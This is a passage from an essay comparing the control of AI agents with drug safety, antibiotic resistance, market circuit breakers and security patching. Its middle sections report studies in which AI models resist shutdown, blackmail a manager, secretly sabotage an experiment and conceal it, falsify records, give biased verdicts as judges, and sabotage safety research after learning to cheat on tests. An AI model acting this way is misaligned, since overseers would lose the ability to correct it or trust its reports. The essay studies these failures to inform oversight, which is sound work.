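Trials before approval miss many harms. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients suffers liver failure, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for AI agents shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 cases among a million users.

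In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted the safety problems that emerged after approval among all 222 new treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Their abstract, which katheride reproduces in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog, reports 123 safety events over a median of 11.7 years: 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The events affected 71 treatments, or 32%, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

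The low number of withdrawals suggests that regulators could usually deal with a problem by changing how doctors used the drug. But a popular drug can harm many people in four years. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale in the United States from 1999 to 2004, and David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, harm that withdrawing the drug did not undo.

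*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 560 treatments approved up to 2019. The FDA later took safety actions on 130 of them, or 23%. A 2007 law had given the agency stronger powers to monitor drugs, but the study found no significant change in the time to a first action after allowing for differences between the drugs. Among drugs that needed action within five years, though, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

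Drugs approved on weaker evidence seem to need more correction. The FDA grants some drugs accelerated approval based on a proxy, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and asks for proof of benefit later. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such cancer drugs. This count includes milder warnings that the other two studies left out, so the rate can't be compared with theirs.

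Mooghali and colleagues also found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses later had safety actions, compared with 24 of the other 39. The 13 drugs may have been riskier, but closer study may also have found more of their harms. A long list of known problems can therefore be a sign of good monitoring. Similarly, an AI developer may report no incidents because its product is safe or because it did little monitoring.

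### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics become less effective because people use them. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in a million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills nearly all of them but leaves a thousand resistant ones. The patient's immune system may kill these. If it does not, and they double every hour, there will be a billion resistant bacteria in about 20 hours. They can also spread to other patients.

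The University of Oxford (2024) reports 1.14 million deaths attributable to antimicrobial resistance in 2021, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. A larger estimate of 4.7 million includes these and all other deaths in which resistance played a part. The World Health Organization was still citing the larger figure in November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026). *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) forecasts that the two figures could reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050.

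Medicine thus already faces something like an opponent, because evolution can make treatments ineffective. But evolution has no foresight, and doctors take advantage of this. They can keep a new antibiotic in reserve, because resistance to it gives no advantage to bacteria that are never exposed to the drug. They can also give two drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists each drug and the mutations are independent, only one in a trillion resists both, so an infection of a billion bacteria will probably contain none that do. Doctors treat tuberculosis with drug combinations partly for this reason.

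An opponent that plans could get round both defences by preparing for a safeguard it had only read about, or by finding a single action that defeats two safeguards together. It could also behave harmlessly until the safeguards were gone, whereas a resistant bacterium cannot choose to appear susceptible during a laboratory test. Antibiotics are becoming less effective even against bacteria, which cannot plan. Their record is therefore only limited reassurance about AI agents that can.

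### Medical devices that change

A drug keeps the same formula for decades, but a developer can update AI software every month. In the United States, a company normally needs new permission to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed companies to get changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

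For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes in brain scans might let the company retrain it for a new make of scanner, provided that it still catches 95% of the strokes in a test set of 1,000. The company would need a new application if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, under which changes that a provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Regulators in both systems steer by limiting the range of changes rather than approving each one.

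The company runs the tests itself, so a passing score can be a poor proxy for accuracy. A version that catches 94% of strokes has about a one in ten chance of reaching the required 95% on a test of 1,000 strokes. If the company retrains the program ten times and releases whichever version passes, it may well release one that is not good enough. Using new test data for each attempt would not solve this problem unless the company also had to count its failed attempts.

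Regulators need to know how devices perform in use, but a 2025 study by Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues suggests that regulators often lack this information. The study examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

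Boris Babic and colleagues studied the reports of harm and malfunction involving AI devices that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023, and found that a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of the reports. The other devices may have been safe, or their failures may have gone unreported, because a hospital that misses a stroke may blame the doctor or bad luck instead of the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect gradual decline.

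### What makes a trial informative

A drug trial can predict what will happen to later patients because they resemble the people in the trial and take the same drug. An AI agent may complete many test tasks and still face tasks in use that don't resemble them, and its developer may replace it within months. If the agent's problems took 4.2 years to emerge, as drugs' problems typically did in Downing's study, hardly anyone would still be using it by then.

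Trials are also tolerable because the harm to each participant is limited and seldom reaches anyone else. TGN1412, for example, injured only the six men who received it. Oral polio vaccine is one of a few exceptions, because its weakened virus can spread from vaccinated children and on rare occasions regains the ability to paralyse, which has caused outbreaks. Harm from an AI agent that drafts letters for a doctor to sign is about as contained as harm from a drug, but a single mistake by an agent that can edit a hospital's whole records system could affect every patient.

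Finally, a drug such as encainide has the same chemistry inside a trial and outside it. Patients and doctors do behave differently when a drug is being tested, so researchers use placebos and conceal who is receiving what. AI models increasingly recognize tests, so agents may not behave the same way inside and outside a test. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, further tests will make its developers more confident without making anyone safer. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because every group is part of the test.

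London's argument is therefore stronger for a program that reads scans than for an agent that can tell where it is and what is at stake. Developers can partly make up for this by auditing samples of the agent's real work, much as regulators monitor drugs after approval. If the agent cannot tell which jobs they will check, it has less opportunity to behave differently for the audit. But audits produce evidence only after the agent has acted, so they protect people only where the agent's mistakes are small enough to repair.

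## Experiments on adversarial optimization by AI

Tests and audits are proxies for what people want from a system, and a system that adapts to them can make them useless. AI systems do adapt, because developers train them by rewarding high scores on some measure of good behaviour. Much of this adaptation happens without the system working against anyone. Whether AI agents are harder to control than banks or bacteria depends on how often they do work against people, and on how capable they are when they do.

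### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's observation about monetary control has become a general law about how proxies fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents, illustrates the regressional type with a basketball coach who picks players by height alone, though the same coach could also run into the other three.

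Regressional failure occurs because a proxy contains noise. Taller basketball players tend to be better, but the tallest applicant is seldom the best. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Candidates who score 4 points above average will then be only 2 points above average in quality, on average. A coach who chooses higher-scoring candidates still improves the team, but by only half the difference in scores.

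Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Causal failure occurs when the controller changes the proxy without changing what it stood for, as a basketball coach would by giving players shoes with thicker soles to make them taller.

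Adversarial failure requires someone else with a different goal, such as a player who knows the rule and pads his shoes. An adversary can also use the controller's effort for its own ends. Suppose a recruiter wants a firm to hire her 10 friends among 100 applicants, and gives them the answers to the entrance test. If the manager hires the top 50, all 10 friends get in. If he hires only the top 12, they still all get in and now make up most of the intake, which stricter selection would normally have improved.

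Optimizing a proxy can do serious harm even without an adversary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of over-optimizing depends on how common very large errors are. With some distributions of error, further optimization is useless, while with others it damages the true goal. Suppose one answer in a million has a fault that the proxy scores very highly. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers probably won't select a faulty one, but picking the highest-scoring of ten million almost certainly will.

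### Over-optimizing a reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers rely too heavily on one. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized answers to score well on the small models, and checked the results with the large one.

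Their simplest method was best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true reward followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient *α* is the initial gain per unit of distance, and *β* is the rate at which the proxy's faults eat into it. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the reward rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls, and is back to zero at *d* = 10. At that point all the optimization has achieved nothing, although the proxy score may still be rising.

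These values illustrate the shape of the curve; no one measured them. Gao and his colleagues went up to 60,000 answers per question, which gives a *d* of about 3.2. Reaching a *d* of 5 this way would take about 200 billion answers per question. However, they chose the formula after seeing data for only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so developers could optimize against them further before the true reward fell. Larger language models did not exploit the proxy more than smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself instead of choosing among its answers, the curve was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that overoptimization also occurs, and fits the same curve, in methods that train on people's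 preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failure. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their experiment is best read as measuring the damage optimization does when the model is not deliberately manipulating the proxy.

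### The off-switch game

An AI agent becomes an opponent if resisting correction serves its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

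Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting without consulting her yields an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and switching itself off yields 0. If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her yields an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot therefore does best by its own standard if it lets her decide.

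If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring then yields

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 2 × *e* = 1.2 − 2*e*

This equals 0.4 when *e* = 0.4, and the robot does better to ignore her if she errs more often than that. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so a robot that is 99% sure its action is good has a reason to defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

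Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot acts on its own estimates of the human's reliability and of *p*, the chance that its action is good. If it is wrongly confident, it will override the human exactly when she most needs to stop it.

The result also depends on the robot's goal. A robot designed only to maximize a fixed score learns nothing useful from the human's decision, because her disapproval is not evidence about the score. It has no reason to defer to her unless defying her would lower the score. The game therefore shows how to make a well-intentioned machine accept correction, but not how to correct a badly intentioned one.

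### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines agents without this built-in deference. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that act as if they had preferences, whether or not they have any inner life.

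The first theorem concerns an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, wants better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake. Given a few further consistency conditions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

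The second theorem suggests that it is hard to make an agent both useful and indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers finding more facts to fewer whenever its running time is the same. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes or count them as equal, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

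The third theorem shows that a patient agent will also make sacrifices to interfere with shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would give up two facts today to gain five tomorrow, and prefers finding ten facts on each day to finding ten today and then shutting down. It must then prefer finding eight today and fifteen tomorrow to finding ten today and shutting down, so it would give up two facts today to keep running. Patience helps make an agent useful on long tasks, but here it also makes the agent harder to stop.

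David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that such theorems support predictions of catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he describes telling his dog to drop something unpleasant. The dog wants to eat it but would rather drop it than disobey. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing might do harm, as in the off-switch game.

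This works for agents that give some weight to what people want, and Thorstad thinks an imperfectly obedient agent is very different from one that ignores urgent warnings of disaster. He seems right that the theorems do not show that such an agent is likely. The theorems are useful to designers, who have to make sure that an agent violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley considered training agents to have a general dislike of tampering with the shutdown button, but did not see how anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough.

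Thornley favors giving up complete preferences, so that an agent ranks outcomes of the same length but has no preference between long and short ones. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid games, where they collected coins efficiently and chose between game lengths at random. Thorstad objects that the agents pass up coins they could have collected by extending the game, and that this loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss is partly intended for an agent that might extend its own running time against its operator's wishes, but it would be a defect in one that has to choose between a quick repair and a thorough one.

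### Asking models to stop

In experiments, existing models show more confusion than the theorems would suggest. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down if they asked for another. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad's summary. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to comply.

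The models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to shut down, and most obeyed once someone told them which took priority. This suggests that the cause was unclear priorities more than a drive to survive. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

A model may also doubt who sent a request to stop. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, reported 63,000 tests on seven models. They inserted requests to stop into records of programming work and gave the models a way to check the request's digital signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

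The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and planted fake requests in files that the models read as part of their work. The table gives results for the set of tasks with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Ignored genuine request, with check | Ignored genuine request, no check | Obeyed planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
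| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on whether a stop request was genuine, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone who could plant a message. A saboteur could exploit that, so obeying every stop request is the wrong target. The check helped nearly every model, so this is partly an engineering problem with an ordinary remedy.

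It helped only partly. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many others carried on working without giving a reason. Most of these failures look like attempts to finish the task despite the request to stop. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stopped when asked, not whether it would resist an operator who ended the program.

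### When a model's aims conflict with its developer's

Other researchers have built scenarios in which a model could benefit from defying people. In a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a model handling a fictional company's email found messages showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to achieve its goal, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

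Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer resort to blackmail in the same test, according to The Jerusalem Post. Part of this improvement may come from the models recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. That rate is still far below the earlier 96%, so training probably accounts for most of the change.

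The 2026 study also looked for new failures. In one scenario, an assistant at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent to further training, and the managers overrule the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Eleven other models concealed interference in 1 of 220 runs. Several of these models also often blocked or changed the experiment but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. They disobeyed, but the team could still correct the interference, which concealment would have prevented.

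In another scenario, some models failed by obeying the user. A company founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors and asks an agent to tidy up the records. DeepSeek V4 falsified them in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs GPT-5.5 refused to help, and in others it secretly warned the investors. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for refusal in such a case and rules out both falsifying the records and secretly warning the investors.

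The most troubling result for anyone who wants AI to supervise AI is that a model's verdict on another model can depend on how the verdict will be used in training. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused an order, for instance to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. When told that this answer would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of cases. It did so in 17% of cases when told that the wrong answer would have that effect instead. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

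Under the original conditions, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. These results don't show that the two models are better judges in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to approve of. The researchers also searched for failures throughout the study and ran most scenarios only 20 times per model. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 15%.

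### How training creates and removes misalignment

The researchers created the conflict in the blackmail test, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a conflict can also grow out of ordinary proxy failure. They took a model trained on text about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to the tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help with safety research, it tried to undermine the work in 12% of runs.

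When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to break rules comes to act like a rule-breaker more generally, whereas one that cheats with permission does not. If so, loopholes in developers' tests can inflate scores and also help to produce a model that works against its developers, even if it was not adversarial when it began to cheat.

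Training can also reduce covert action, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that people need. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught two models to reason about principles that forbid it. Across 26 kinds of test, covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

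Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In 12 of its 20 runs at the fictional laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test, and it concealed its interference about as often in those runs as in the rest. A model that suspects a test might be playing along with what looks like a story. Realistic material should make this less likely. Biyani and colleagues found that AI judges were less likely to recognize tests built from developers' real conversations than those built from standard benchmarks.

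### Chimpanzees and hot messes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, was repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1970s, several teams reported that chimpanzees had learned to use sign language. When Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that studies of scheming similarly relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and attributed wants and beliefs to models without sufficient evidence.

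The criticism fits the blackmail study fairly well. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may continue the story that the emails set up, so its threats do not show that it has a lasting wish to survive. The later experiment on judges partly answers the objection. It changed one sentence about consequences and kept the transcripts the same, so the difference in the answers must come from that sentence. The result still does not show that the model has a stable goal outside such prompts. Blackmail by a model could harm its target even without such a goal.

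A different objection is that models may be too inconsistent to pursue a bad goal for long. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. If it is equally likely to read 2 degrees too high or too low, its squared error is still 4, but all of it is variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error due to variance. A schemer's errors would be mostly bias, since they would all serve its goal.

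Hägele and colleagues tested each model at least 30 times on every science question, programming task and safety test. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. In one family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

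This is good news for controllability in one sense, because people have plenty of experience with accidents. For example, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number. But incoherence measures only the share of error that is random, so a model could make mostly random mistakes and still have a few consistent and dangerous ones. The tasks also had well-defined correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. MacDiarmid's cheating model is an example of developers rewarding the wrong thing.

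### A single coordinated opponent

Currency traders and resistant microbes also defeat controls. The particular fear about AI agents is that one could predict how its controllers will test it and respond to it, and that many could act together as one opponent. Microbes cannot predict what their controllers will do. Traders can, as the attack on sterling showed, but they compete with one another.

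Fair evidence suggests that models can take their controllers into account. Some recognize tests and behave differently in them, and some models acting as judges changed their verdicts because of what developers would do with those verdicts. In the judging experiment, though, the prompt included the developers' plan. Nobody in these studies observed a model working out an unfamiliar oversight system over weeks and planning around it.

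The evidence for coordination is much weaker. When copies of GPT-5.5 were faced with the same fraudulent founder, some helped him, some refused and some reported him. Copies of a model may therefore have the coordination problems of a corporation, even though they start out identical. Agents that respond so differently to the same situation would be unreliable conspirators, as the findings on incoherence also suggest.

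An agent and the judge that checks its work could still fail together without communicating. If the agent sabotages work because it objects to it, a judge with the same values may share the objection and pass the work. Lynch and colleagues found each of these behaviors separately, in different models, but did not find them together. The risk of the two occurring together is greatest when a company uses one model both to do its work and to check it. Using a checker from another developer should reduce the risk if the two models do not share the same objections.

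## Speed, irreversibility and the time left for correction

An AI agent that isn't working against anyone can still do lasting damage if it acts faster than people can respond. Correction works only when people respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Speed and permanence, the two remaining reasons for treating AI agents differently from economies, therefore matter mostly in combination. People can tolerate a fast fault if they can undo its effects later. They can also tolerate a fault that would cause permanent harm, provided it develops slowly enough for them to stop it first.

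### Response time

Suppose a company needs 72 hours to detect a fault, choose a remedy and put it into effect. If the harm doubles every 8 hours, it doubles nine times in that period and becomes 512 times as large. If it doubles every 30 days, it grows by only about 7%. In general, harm that doubles every *d* hours grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a response time of *T* hours.

If the harm becomes irreversible at 100 times its initial size and doubles every 8 hours, the company has about 53 hours to stop it, so a 72-hour response comes too late. If the harm doubles every 30 days, the company has more than six months.

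A faster response helps a great deal against fast harm. Cutting the response time from 72 hours to 36 reduces the growth from 512-fold to about 23-fold. But the gain depends on which part of the response the company can shorten. If 60 of the 72 hours pass before anyone notices the fault, quicker meetings will save very little time.

Some harm happens all at once. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, no response is fast enough to prevent the loss. A backup solves this problem by making the deletion reversible. Staged dosing in drug trials instead slows people's exposure so that researchers have time to react.

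### Late corrections

A delayed response can also make a feedback loop unstable, as with the radiators that stay hot after the heating has switched off. A longer delay makes the swings worse. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and each minute the bather turns the tap by the full error she feels. If she felt each change at once, one turn would be enough. If the water takes an extra minute to reach her, she makes a full correction, still feels cold water and makes another. The temperature then swings between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold for as long as she continues. With a two-minute delay the swings grow, first to 20 degrees too hot and then to 40 too cold.

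She can reduce the swings by correcting only half the error each time. With the one-minute delay, the water then overshoots by 2.5 degrees and settles. But gentle corrections are slow, which is a problem if the harm doubles every few hours. Central banks can usually act gradually despite the long lags in monetary policy, because inflation seldom spins out of control within a week.

Developers can overcorrect when they act on outdated feedback. If a company restricts an agent in response to last month's complaints after already fixing their cause, the agent may start refusing ordinary work. Users may then complain about the refusals, leading the company to loosen the restrictions too far.

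### The flash crash

Machines that act faster than people are more established in stock markets than in most other institutions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered in just over half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the trading records of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

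The program sold faster when trading volume rose, but volume that afternoon was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were raising it by passing contracts among themselves. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%, and outstanding buy orders were below 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

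Five seconds is too short for a phone call, so the exchange could act in time only because people had decided beforehand what would trigger a pause. The pause suited the problem because buyers had become scarce while the companies behind the shares were still worth about as much as they had been at lunchtime. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. The fund's selling program did not react to the pause and kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts.

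The pause covered only one contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which took buyers out of the market just when sellers needed them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment*, said that such differences in rules had made the disruption worse. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, so most of that harm was reversible.

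Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of everyone else. They recommend more short pauses in trading, each followed by a coordinated reopening.

### Knight Capital

Two years later a single firm had a similar accident and could not undo it. The SEC (2013) found that Knight Capital had left a defective function in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight incorrectly installed new code in that system, and on 1 August some customers' orders triggered the defective function. The system could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

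By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought a net $3.5 billion or so of 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion or so of 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, the orders continued while technicians looked for the cause. Knight had a tool that monitored risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that it could not stop orders automatically when the firm passed its own financial limits. According to the SEC's order, technicians also tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which caused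 the old fault to appear on those servers too.

Knight could have limited the damage without understanding what had gone wrong. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. A simple counter of this kind could have stopped the trading within seconds and given technicians time to look for the cause. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the loss remained, and within a week Knight needed $400 million from outside investors to survive.

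### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Knight's staff had to correct only their own computers, but the response to flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, depended on the owners of millions of servers. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could see how to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the small team of maintainers had known about the problem.

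In early August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to turn the bugs into a working attack that could take over a server. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the secret repair work, which took about ten weeks, changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The plan was to give the fix to the largest hosting companies before anyone published it.

Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, while the work was still secret. On 20 October details began to appear on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The maintainers released the fix the next day. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions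 by late that evening (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*).

Repair was far slower. The security company Qualys estimated that owners had patched only 0.13% of PHP installations within 12 hours, or 199,000 of about 156 million, as *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) reports. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The US government's cybersecurity agency later gave federal bodies three days to patch, while Amazon argued that organizations should measure such delays in hours.

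The damage was still much smaller than many people had feared. On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. Two days later Whittaker judged that mass hacking had largely been averted. He credited secrecy, which had mostly lasted long enough to protect the largest hosts, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Security companies helped by filtering traffic, since one filter can cover millions of unpatched sites. One, Defiant, blocked more than 74,000 attempts against the WordPress sites it protects. Other organizations shut down their websites as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

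By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage alone cannot answer that, because successful precautions would also have limited the damage. No one knows whether the early attackers used AI. They may have stolen the details from people who had them.

AI did reduce the time the maintainers had to fix the bugs. For two years they could reasonably ignore them, because an attack seemed too difficult. Then an AI model helped make one practical, and the repair became urgent. Other old software presumably contains bugs that people have set aside for the same reason.

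### What a circuit breaker needs

A household circuit breaker cuts the power before a wire overheats. This works because current is easy to measure and closely related to the danger, the breaker trips automatically, and all the circuit's electricity passes through it. A house without power is also fairly safe. Knight had no automatic cutoff, and the E-mini pause covered only part of the market.

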